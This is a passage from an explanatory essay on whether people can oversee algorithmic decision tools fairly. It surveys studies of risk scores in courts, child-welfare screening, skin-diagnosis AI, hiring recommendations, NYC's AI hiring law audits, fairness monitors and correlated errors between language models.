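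People also reject good advice. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even though it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where any forecaster will sometimes be wrong. Rejection can be very common. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in pretrial decisions, and the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants. Green and Chen (2019) report in *Disparate Interactions* that the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. The judges may have had good reasons to detain some of these defendants, so the low rate doesn't prove they were wrong.

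In selective adherence, a person follows advice that fits her stereotypes and rejects advice that does not. This is particularly hard to notice because she can agree with the advice equally often for each group. Suppose a tool rates 50 of 100 people in each of two groups as high-risk. For group A, an officer accepts every high-risk rating but changes 10 low-risk ratings to high. For group B, she accepts every low-risk rating but changes 10 high-risk ratings to low. She agrees with the tool 90% of the time in both groups, yet she treats 60 people in group A as high-risk and only 40 in group B. To detect this, an organisation has to record the direction of each override as well as how often she overrides the tool.

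### Taking sex or race out of the advice

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that keeping protected attributes out of a machine's advice can fail to make the advice fairer if the person who gets it is already biased.

In their model, a decision-maker estimates something, such as a test score, for people from two groups. She believes that the groups' averages differ by δ, while the true difference is Δ. A machine gives her an average from n earlier cases, half of them from each group. If it pools the groups, she learns about the general level of the scores but nothing about the difference, so her estimates for the two groups stay δ apart. If it gives her a separate average for each group, she moves towards the truth, and the expected difference between her estimates becomes

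(σ²δ + ½nτ²Δ) / (σ² + ½nτ²),

where σ² is the variance of individual scores and τ² is larger the less sure she is about each group's average.

Suppose the decision-maker thinks men score 10 points higher than women, but the true difference is 2 points. If σ is 20, τ is 5 and n is 96, separate averages for men and women reduce the gap she believes in to (400 × 10 + 1,200 × 2) / 1,600 = 4 points.

| Expected gap between men and women | Pooled average | Separate averages |
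|---|---|---|
| Software uses the average directly | 0 points | 2 points |
| A biased person decides with the average | 10 points | 4 points |

Leaving out sex removes the gap between men and women if software decides, but if a person prejudiced against women decides, it leaves her prejudice intact. Giving her separate averages for men and women would help only if she were willing to learn from them, not if she held her belief dogmatically or simply preferred men. If the earlier scores were themselves biased, she would learn that bias too.

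Gillis and her co-authors then ran an experiment in which 1,241 online participants made 14,248 guesses about how well other people had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with an average score from other test-takers. This average was randomly either pooled across men and women or calculated separately for each. Women had done better overall. In a sample weighted to resemble the real test-takers, participants who saw pooled averages guessed that men had done better, while those who saw separate averages guessed that men and women had done about equally well.

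The result changes when the comparison is between men and women of the same age and education. Participants rated them about equally with pooled averages, but rated the women higher with separate averages. The separate averages made the guesses more accurate but widened the gap between otherwise similar people, so whether they also made the guesses fairer depends on the fairness criterion. The 2023 version of the paper calls the experiment "preliminary and incomplete", which is a reason not to put much weight on the size of these effects.

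### Laypeople and a risk score

Green and Chen looked for selective adherence in predictions about defendants. They built a risk tool from American court records. In June 2018, they asked 554 online workers to estimate the chance that defendants would be arrested again or miss a court date if a judge released them before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and earned more for accurate estimates. A randomly chosen group of 304 participants also saw the tool's estimates.

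The advice helped participants judge defendants more accurately. If any estimate of 50% or more counts as an alarm, participants without the advice gave false alarms for 17.7% of the defendants who caused no trouble, and participants with it gave them for 14.8%. But the tool alone gave false alarms for only 10.1%, so most participants would have done better by copying it.

To see how much the tool influenced people, Green and Chen calculated for each defendant

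I = (t − c) / (r − c),

where r is the tool's estimate, t is the average estimate of participants who saw it, and c is the average of those who did not. If people would otherwise say 40%, the tool's estimate is 50%, and people who see it say 46%, then I = 0.6. When the tool's estimate was lower than people's own, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Participants also went above the tool's estimate in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

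These differences are fairly small in absolute terms. When the tool's estimate was higher than the person's, it raised the person's estimate by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. The difference between those averages could be due to chance, although an analysis of the individual predictions found it statistically significant. The advice also achieved roughly 39% of the possible reduction in false alarms for each race.

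Whether a warning would help depends on why people went above the tool's estimate. Once Green and Chen accounted for defendants' previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates, race no longer explained these deviations. The tool had already used those facts, so participants were in effect counting them twice, and Black defendants had longer records on average. A participant warned about racial prejudice might have done the same, sincerely believing he was responding to the record.

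Participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how accurate or fair it had been on the defendants they saw. This supports the typology in one respect, because users who cannot detect a bias themselves need someone else to tell them about it. But each participant saw only 25 cases, which might have been too few even for a statistician to judge the tool's accuracy or fairness.

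### Judges with other aims

Real judges know more about a defendant than a short profile contains, and they want to do more than predict crime. In the early 2000s Virginia added a statistical risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies. The guidelines recommended diversion from jail or prison for defendants who scored below a cutoff, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

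*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants whose risk scores were just below the cutoff for recommending diversion with defendants just above it. The two groups should have been nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score clearly influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended for diversion. Total incarceration did not fall, and there was no robust evidence of less reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

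One reason was the defendants' age. Young people had high scores because they reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret such deviations as a sign that judges had other objectives. A judge may fully agree that a 19-year-old is high-risk and still think he deserves a shorter sentence. Teaching that judge about the tool's errors would not, and should not, change the decision.

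The findings on race are harder to defend in this way. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. The disparity grew in the courts where the score influenced judges most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. This difference in leniency looks like selective adherence by professionals.

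### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns its records on a family into a score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

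The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool might, for instance, have counted no earlier child welfare involvement for a family that had a lot of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores workers saw. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Overall, the tool did not significantly reduce or increase the racial and socioeconomic disparities that the study examined.

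A worker who never looked at the score would also disagree with it more often when it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore first checked whether the tool had affected workers' decisions, and found that decisions changed markedly after it was introduced. The evidence is still limited, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, the errors were not randomly assigned, and a "right" score was only what the tool would have calculated from correct data, which may differ from the child's true risk.

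Workers could also catch these errors by reviewing the case, because the family's records showed the history that the tool had missed. A bias in the model itself would not show up in the records. Suppose the tool overestimates the risk to children in families that use public services, because the county holds more data about them. The records would all be correct, but the score would still be too high. The Allegheny study is good evidence that people can catch individual mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can correct a systematic unfairness that someone has described to them.

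### The skin-examination example, tested

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing the typology's example. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries and showed them photographs from a set of 364. The set covered 46 skin diseases, but most of the photographs showed one of eight main diseases. For each photograph, doctors typed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood, saw the system's suggestion if it differed from theirs, and chose whether to use it. They then learned the right answer.

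Without help, doctors were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Here is how often the leading diagnosis was right for the eight main diseases, and what the system did to that gap:

| | Without advice | With advice | Gap between light and dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% | No significant increase |
| Primary-care doctors | 13% | 22% | Wider by 5 percentage points |

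The low figures partly reflect the difficulty of the task, since doctors had a single photograph and could not question the patient. Groh and colleagues estimate that primary-care doctors gained roughly eight points on light skin and three on dark skin with the advice. Patients with dark skin would still have benefited, but less than patients with light skin.

This result is awkward for informed reliance because the system was fair. It was right 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy across skin tones, so there was little bias to teach doctors about. The gap grew because the generalists used equally good advice less well on dark skin. Groh and colleagues suggest that the system prompted doctors to consider diseases they could not rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Even without advice, primary-care doctors who said that all or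 most of their patients were white were seven points less accurate on dark skin.

A lesson about the doctors would therefore have been more useful. A generalist who disagrees with this system about a rash on dark skin should probably give its suggestion more weight than usual, because her own judgement is weaker on dark skin and the system's is not. The typology's lesson covers only the machine's unfairness, not the user's. The experiment tested neither lesson, because doctors were told only that the system was "not perfectly accurate".

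### Why some people catch errors

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concludes from a wide range of research that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require of them. The hotline workers, however, did part of it, which seems to be due more to their circumstances than to their character.

| People who decided | What they had besides the machine's inputs | What they did with the advice |
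|---|---|---|
| Hotline workers | The call itself, and correct records | Followed wrong scores less often |
| Online participants | The defendant's race and sex | Did worse than the tool |
| Virginia judges | The rest of the case | Followed it in part, while pursuing other aims |
| Doctors | Medical training, but the same photograph | Became more accurate, though less so for generalists on dark skin |

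Independent information probably matters most. A person can correct a score only if she has information that the tool lacks, or can see that the tool is wrong. Green and Chen's profiles contained the tool's five inputs plus race and sex, so participants had almost nothing legitimate to add. This makes their experiment a rather harsh test of what people can contribute.

Training gives people a judgement of their own to compare with the advice. Workers at Allegheny's hotline made these decisions before the score existed, so the experienced ones already had a way of judging a call. Someone who learns the job with the score on the screen may never develop one. In Groh and colleagues' study, wrong suggestions did most harm when the doctor had no correct diagnosis of their own. When given a wrong suggestion, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it less than 2% of the time. When all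 of a doctor's own diagnoses were wrong too, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary-care doctors 14%.

Checking a machine's advice also takes time. Half of Green and Chen's participants finished the whole task, including the tutorial and surveys, within 12 minutes, so they averaged less than half a minute per defendant. A hotline worker who compares a score with a family's history needs longer than that.

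Incentives can push people towards or away from the advice. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. The only change that Virginia's separate score for sex offenders allowed was longer sentences for high-risk defendants, yet the average sentence fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges politically. In Allegheny County, workers needed permission to dismiss the highest-risk calls but not to investigate low-scoring ones, so they could more easily correct a score that was too low than one that was too high.

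### Do warnings, explanations and training help?

A warning can make people more sceptical without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a tool that is right in 80 of them.

| | Right advice she accepts (of 80) | Wrong advice she accepts (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 76 | 16 | 80 |
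| After a general warning | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| After a lesson on when the tool fails | 76 | 10 | 86 |

The general warning makes her accept wrong advice less often, so it would look successful in a study that measured only this. But she also rejects 12 additional correct recommendations and ends up making fewer correct decisions than before. If most of those 12 concerned one group of applicants, the warning would also have made her decisions less fair.

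*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025, that measured whether people accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers tried various remedies to help people do this. Seven studies found that the remedy helped, five that it did harm, and six found no clear effect. This record gives little reason to assume that a remedy will work because it sounds sensible. However, the counts don't measure the size of the effects or the quality of each remedy, and 20 of the 22 studies used novices, who may respond differently from a doctor or a loan officer.

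Explanations of a machine's output do not always make a person's decisions fairer. *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (Schöffer, 2023) reports an online study in which people could override a machine's guesses about the occupations of people described in short biographies. Whether they did so depended on whether the explanation disclosed that the machine had used gender, and these differences had opposing effects on the fairness of the final decisions. One possible reason is that a user who sees that the machine relied on the word "she" has grounds to distrust the guess but still does not know whether it is wrong. An explanation that mentions only job-related words may also reassure the user when the machine has inferred gender from the names of clubs and colleges.

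Small design choices can also have large effects. Groh and colleagues gave doctors three buttons for making the system's suggestion their leading diagnosis, adding it to their list, or ignoring it. When the leading-diagnosis button came last instead of first, leading diagnoses were less accurate, by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and 7 for primary-care doctors. For dermatologists, the order of the buttons affected accuracy about as much as having the advice did.

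These studies are also getting old. Virginia's scores date from the early 2000s, the Allegheny tool from 2016 and Green and Chen's experiment from 2018, and in all three the advice was a number or a simple recommendation. A language model can give a doctor several paragraphs of fluent argument. This might help her find a mistake or make a wrong answer harder to resist, and studies of risk scores can't show which is more likely.

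### Trying out the lesson

Green proposes requiring government agencies to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before adopting it, and letting the public review that evidence. For informed reliance, an agency would have to test the training it gives people on using the algorithm, as well as the algorithm itself.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, could serve as a model for measuring how a machine's advice changes decisions. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges there saw a defendant's Public Safety Assessment, a set of pretrial risk scores, in only some cases, chosen at random. Imai and colleagues (2020) studied one judge's decisions from the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Because the cases were chosen at random, a difference between decisions made with and without the scores can be attributed to the scores.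 This is much harder to establish when every judge starts using a tool at once.

It is harder to tell whether the scores improve decisions. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released, just as no one can observe whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which uses the same trial, notes that even the choice between cash bail and a signature bond, a release on a written promise, does not fully determine whether a defendant goes free. The judge may also carry habits from cases with scores into cases without them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) redistributes the Dane County cases among simulated judges to examine how the design of such a trial affects its results. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a newer trial in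 Utah, including all the information the judges had, to compare judges alone, judges with the tool, and the tool alone.

A trial of the lesson could use past cases with known outcomes, some with correct advice and some with the error that the lesson describes. For each group of patients or defendants, researchers would count how often people with and without the lesson accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose a clinic used 200 cases, 100 of them from patients with dark skin, and the app was wrong in 30 of those 100. If the lesson works, doctors who had taken it should reject more of the 30 than doctors who had not, without also rejecting many of the other 70. The clinic can only write the lesson or set up this test if it already knows what the app gets wrong.

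## When a system's bias is hidden, does a second check help?

Informed reliance doesn't help an employer that suspects its interview software is biased but doesn't know how. For this case, the 2021 typology includes supervised reliance, which adds a second check on the advice the recruiter gets.

A manager could reread individual files, an analyst could compare rates over hundreds of decisions, or another automated system could test the advice. How much each check adds depends on what the recruiter would catch alone.

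### Fair and unfair advice, followed equally

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant did sums for five minutes, to represent performance at work. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to send back, to represent repayment.

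The researchers used these results to build two kinds of advisory system. The "fair" one used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" one also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had advice from the fair system, a third had advice from the generic system, and a third had none. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they had chosen performed.

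The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but neither very often. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice.

A weak influence still matters if it is always in the same direction. Professionals without advice somewhat favoured women. With advice from the fair system they no longer did, and with advice from the generic system they discriminated against women. Suppose a system recommends the man in each of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, and people who would otherwise choose men and women equally often pick the recommended candidate 55% of the time. Then 550 men and 450 women get jobs. The system has changed only 50 of the 1,000 choices, and a manager who reread the files would find it hard to tell which.

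The researchers told people who used the generic system that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so the bias in this experiment was not hidden. This makes the result even more discouraging, since a supervisor who only suspects a bias knows less than these participants did. But the participants also had a motive to accept the advice, because they earned more for picking applicants who did well, and the generic system was right just over 91% of the time on the researchers' data, compared with under 85% for the fair one. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so the motive is probably realistic.

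Participants' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices about as much with either system as without one, so making the advice fair did not remove that source of bias. A second checker would have to examine the recruiter's choices as well as the software's scores.

### Equally good candidates

In a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how much human review helps when nobody tells the reviewer about the AI's bias.

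The researchers had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, from usher to nurse practitioner. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the purpose of the study. The researchers had checked that the four qualified candidates had equally good work histories, and used names and club memberships to indicate race.

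The recommendations were simulated, but the researchers based some on biases they had measured in real language models. For well-paid jobs, one version favoured white candidates over Black ones 83.5% of the time. Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose white and other candidates at the same rate. With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time, whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Hiring experience made no difference.

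These participants followed the advice much more than the European professionals did, probably because the candidates were equally good. Neither choice was a mistake, so accepting a recommendation had no downside. The Joint Research Centre's applicants differed in several ways, and the professionals had their own views about which differences mattered. A real shortlist contains both close calls and easy ones. A hidden bias would most influence the close calls, where a manager who rereads the file will agree that the chosen candidate was a reasonable choice.

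Each participant also saw only two scenarios with biased advice, too few to tell bias from chance. Participants did a little better if they first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations. Those who took it were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes about race and status. Such a test might make people more alert to a familiar prejudice, but it can hardly alert them to a bias nobody has thought of.

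### Recruiters at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of real recruiting. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has shown them 100 recommended candidates at the start of each search, whom they can check or skip. The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Recruiters checked the recommendations for 37,070 jobs and skipped them for 21,695.

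The measure of gender balance was the rate at which women with available CVs reached each stage, divided by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means demographic parity, and a lower ratio means women were less likely to reach that stage.

| | Listed or seen | Opened | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.642 | – | 0.699 (hypothetical) |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 |
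| Recruiters who checked them, in total | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.854 |
| Candidates from the recommendations | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Candidates from later searches | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 |

If the software had contacted its own top candidates, as many as the recruiter contacted for each job, it would have contacted women at 70% of the rate for men. Recruiters who checked the recommendations and then searched for themselves reached 85%. The lists also became more balanced at each stage, as recruiters looked at candidates more closely. This does not seem to have lowered quality, since candidates on more balanced lists were no less likely to respond positively.

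Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software achieve more together than separately, based on the difference between 0.813 and 0.854. (Their text gives the difference as 0.063, but the figures in their table differ by 0.041.) However, recruiters chose when to check the recommendations, often according to the industry or how hard the job seemed, and those choices alone could have produced the difference.

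For example, suppose half of all CVs belong to women, and a recruiter contacts men and women within each occupation at the same rate. At Jobindex, 81% of electricians' CVs belong to men, and 71% of nurses' and midwives' CVs belong to women. If half of the recruiter's vacancies are for electricians and half for nurses, her overall ratio is about 0.81. If 55% are for nurses, it rises to 0.89. This small change in the mix of jobs moves the ratio by twice the difference in question, even though she still contacts men and women in the same occupation at the same rate.

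A ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination, because the calculation compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, qualified or not. The ratios also vary widely between occupations. Recruiters contacted women at 59% of the men's rate among electricians, but at over three times the men's rate in hairdressing and personal care.

### Why the two studies differ

The Jobindex and Joint Research Centre studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. At Jobindex, recruiters clearly improved on what the software would have done alone. The European professionals probably did too, since the generic system strongly favoured men and the professionals followed its advice only weakly. The studies disagree about whether people decide more fairly with biased advice than with none. The Joint Research Centre has better evidence on that question because it assigned people to the systems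 at random.

Part of the Jobindex data points the same way. The candidates recruiters took from the recommendations were less balanced (0.791) than those of recruiters who never looked at the recommendations (0.813). Only the later searches were more balanced (0.876). One possible explanation is that the recommendations had already supplied many of the suitable men, so later searches turned up relatively more women. That could explain the later searches but not the higher total, which may come from the mix of jobs or from a real benefit.

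Differences in working conditions could also make a real benefit plausible. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, whereas the professionals in Italy and Germany saw each applicant's gender, and those with the generic system also saw a grade for it. A recruiter who cannot see gender cannot easily favour men, though she may still favour career histories that are more common among men. Jobindex's recruiters could also look beyond the software's list, while the professionals had to choose one of two people. Finally, the recruiters could see how many of the candidates they contacted responded positively. The professionals got no such feedback and complained about the lack of it in the interviews.

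### A second person

None of these studies compared recruiters with and without a supervisor, so the evidence about a second person is indirect. It suggests that a manager who sees the same file and score as the recruiter will add little. Suppose the software makes 100 biased recommendations and the recruiter rejects 20. A manager who is equally good at spotting them, and works independently, will reject 16 of the remaining 80. If she takes the recruiter's approval as a sign that the recommendation was sound, she will reject fewer.

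She could do better by judging a sample of files before seeing the score or the recruiter's choice. She could also review the recruiter's overrides, as Gaudeul and colleagues suggest. This would reveal some of the recruiter's own bias, but not bias in the advice the recruiter accepts.

### Monitoring the rates

An analyst can find a hidden bias without knowing its cause. The Jobindex study did this through aggregate monitoring, which showed that the software recommended women less often than men. Recruiters could not have seen this because Jobindex hid candidates' gender from them. Measuring each stage separately also showed where the imbalance was greatest.

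Such monitoring needs information, such as gender, that it may be wise to hide from recruiters. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in September 2021, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names for many CVs. In tests, this method assigned a gender to 94.5% of people and was nearly always right. An employer that had also deleted the names could not have used it.

An employer cannot tell from a ratio alone whether the software or the recruiter caused an imbalance, but could find out by withholding the score from recruiters in a random sample of cases, as the Dane County trial did with judges. If recruiters select 33% of women without the score and 30% with it, and there is no such fall for men, the score is probably harming women, even if nobody can explain how. To detect that fall reliably, the employer would need about 3,800 women in each group, by the formula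 used earlier for identity checks. A large recruitment platform could manage this in weeks, but a company that hires 50 people a year could not, and would have to rely on the software's vendor, which can combine data from many customers.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends continuous monitoring too. It also suggests giving deciders data on their own performance and possible biases, which might help a recruiter who selects too few women but has never had reason to check.

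### What happened in New York

New York City began requiring a form of aggregate monitoring in July 2023. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, to publish the results and to notify candidates.

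In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" because the city handled complaints poorly and reviewed employers' compliance inaccurately, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

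The agency had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An employer that ignored the law was therefore harder to catch than one that published an unfavorable result. The law also has exemptions if people are still involved in the process, according to GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test*. If an employer can avoid an audit by having a recruiter make the final decision, the law does not cover the arrangement in which Wilson and colleagues' participants reproduced the software's bias.

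The Comptroller's findings show that a second group of people can find a great deal that the first group missed. The Comptroller's staff had advantages that a recruiter's own manager lacks, because they worked for a different government and had no stake in the agency's earlier conclusions. The findings concern enforcement, so they do not show whether the bias audits that employers did publish made hiring fairer.

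### A monitor for single decisions

A small employer without enough cases to compare rates could instead use software to test each decision. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) propose a runtime fairness monitor, which checks whether a system treats similar people similarly. In their example, a university uses software to score PhD applicants based on the rank of their last university, their grades and a test result.

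1. The university writes a "fairness contract". This contains a measure of how different two applicants are, a measure of how different two scores are, and a rule for how large a difference in scores is acceptable for a given difference between applicants.
2. When the system scores a real applicant, the monitor invents a slightly different one and has the system score him too.
3. The monitor calculates F = f(d) − s, where d is the difference between the two applicants, f(d) is the largest acceptable difference in their scores, and s is the actual difference. If F is negative, the scores differ too much.
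4. The monitor alters the invented applicant and repeats the calculation. It keeps the new version if F has fallen, and sometimes even if F has risen, so that the search does not get stuck.
5. When time runs out, the monitor shows the overseer the real applicant's score, the invented applicant who produced the lowest F, and that F divided by f(d).

Suppose Alexa scores 55 points and an almost identical invented applicant scores 70, when the contract allows a difference of 5. Then F is 5 − 15 = −10, and the overseer sees −10/5 = −2, which means the difference is three times the limit.

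In Biewer and colleagues' story, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants. One of them, Alexa, scores so low that the university would reject her without further consideration. An invented applicant who differs from her only in having attended the university ranked just below hers scores high enough to stay in. The overseer investigates and finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, so the system may be discriminating by race even though it never used race. The overseer rejects another flagged applicant, John, who has an average score despite getting 13% on the test.

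This is close to what supervised reliance requires, because the overseer did not need to know where the bias was. A person could hardly have compared thousands of applicants with thousands of imaginary ones. But the researchers call this hypothetical story a toy example, and they had not yet tested whether people make better decisions with the monitor.

The fairness contract is also hard to write. Suppose hiring software deducts ten points for a two-year career break, and more women than men have taken such breaks. The monitor will flag the deduction only if the contract treats a break of that length as a trivial difference between applicants. So before the monitor can help, the employer has to decide whether career breaks should count.

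The check also looks only for inconsistent treatment of individuals, not for differences between groups. Biewer and colleagues suggest keeping a log of its results to see whether some groups get more warnings than others. An unfair case may still exist even if the search finds nothing. An overseer who takes the lack of a warning as proof of fairness could end up checking less carefully than before.

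### A second model

A simpler check is for an employer to have another model score the same applicants and to send any disagreement to a person. This works well if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same ones. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 language models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so an employer that picks the two most accurate models may get two with the same faults.

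Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and counted differences from their own ratings as errors. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between the errors was about 0.65. These ratings are partly subjective, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements with the researchers.

They then simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each using a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants to interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews at all. If the firms had chosen independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Applicants rejected by one firm may therefore find no second opinion at the others. The simulation doesn't show that the models rejected them wrongly, because 20 firms with perfect judgement would all have interviewed the same quarter and excluded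 the other 75%.

Newer models have not removed the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models that acted as judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. For ten judges this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the estimate of Hossain and colleagues. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because with a correlation of 0.21 even a thousand would be worth fewer than five. At the 0.65 found for résumés, two models would be worth about 1.2.

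Using a different type of system for the second check may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and specialised decision models were also correlated, so passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

The average correlation may understate how hard it is to catch hidden bias. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 able men through ordinary mistakes. It wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 able women, 50 through ordinary mistakes and 50 through a bias it learned from past hiring. A second model trained on similar records catches nine in ten of the ordinary mistakes but shares the bias.

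| | Able men wrongly rejected | Able women wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 50 | 100 |
| After the second model's check | 5 | 55 |

Both groups are better off, and the employer will see far fewer mistakes. But an able woman, who was twice as likely as an able man to be wrongly rejected before the check, is eleven times as likely afterwards. Agreement between the models would also make the recruiter more confident in the remaining rejections, most of which are due to the bias.

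Biewer and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem because it only tests whether the first system is consistent, without judging who is a good applicant. An employer that still wants a second model should first find out which mistakes the two share. Hossain and colleagues recommend doing this with a small set of trusted examples. In hiring, these could be past applicants whom several people had assessed carefully without seeing any score. The set would need enough women and members of minorities to show whether both models make mistakes on the same people.

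## Can people and machines share decisions case by case?

Two models often make the same mistakes, but a person may make different ones. A lender might therefore get better decisions by giving some applications to its software and others to a clerk. This works only if the lender can tell in advance which is more likely to be right about a given application.

### Three ways to share

The simplest way to share decisions is abstention. The software gives each answer a confidence score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software decides the case; otherwise, a person does. With a higher threshold, the software decides fewer cases but usually gets a larger share of them right.

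A learned deferral rule estimates how likely the model and the person each are to be right about a case, and passes the case to the person only when the person would probably do better.

A decision can also require the person and the machine to agree. Suppose a lender pays out only if the software and a clerk both accept the applicant's identity. If each wrongly accepts 10% of impostors and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of impostors get through. But if each wrongly rejects 5% of genuine applicants in one group and 10% in another, together they reject almost 10% and 19%, so the gap between the groups grows from 5 percentage points to about 9. Requiring agreement therefore makes most sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. It also saves little work, because the clerk still has to check everyone the software accepts.

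### Comparing the machine with the person

A system that shares decisions well should send a case to a person when

P(machine wrong | case) > P(person wrong | case) + review cost.

Each probability concerns cases like this one, not the average case. The review cost puts the person's time into the same unit as mistakes. A cost of 2 percentage points means that the lender would accept two additional mistakes to avoid reviewing 100 applications. Here is how the rule would treat three types of application:

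| | Software wrong | Clerk wrong | Clerk wrong, plus review cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 4% | 10% | 12% | Software |
| Blurred photograph | 15% | 10% | 12% | Clerk |
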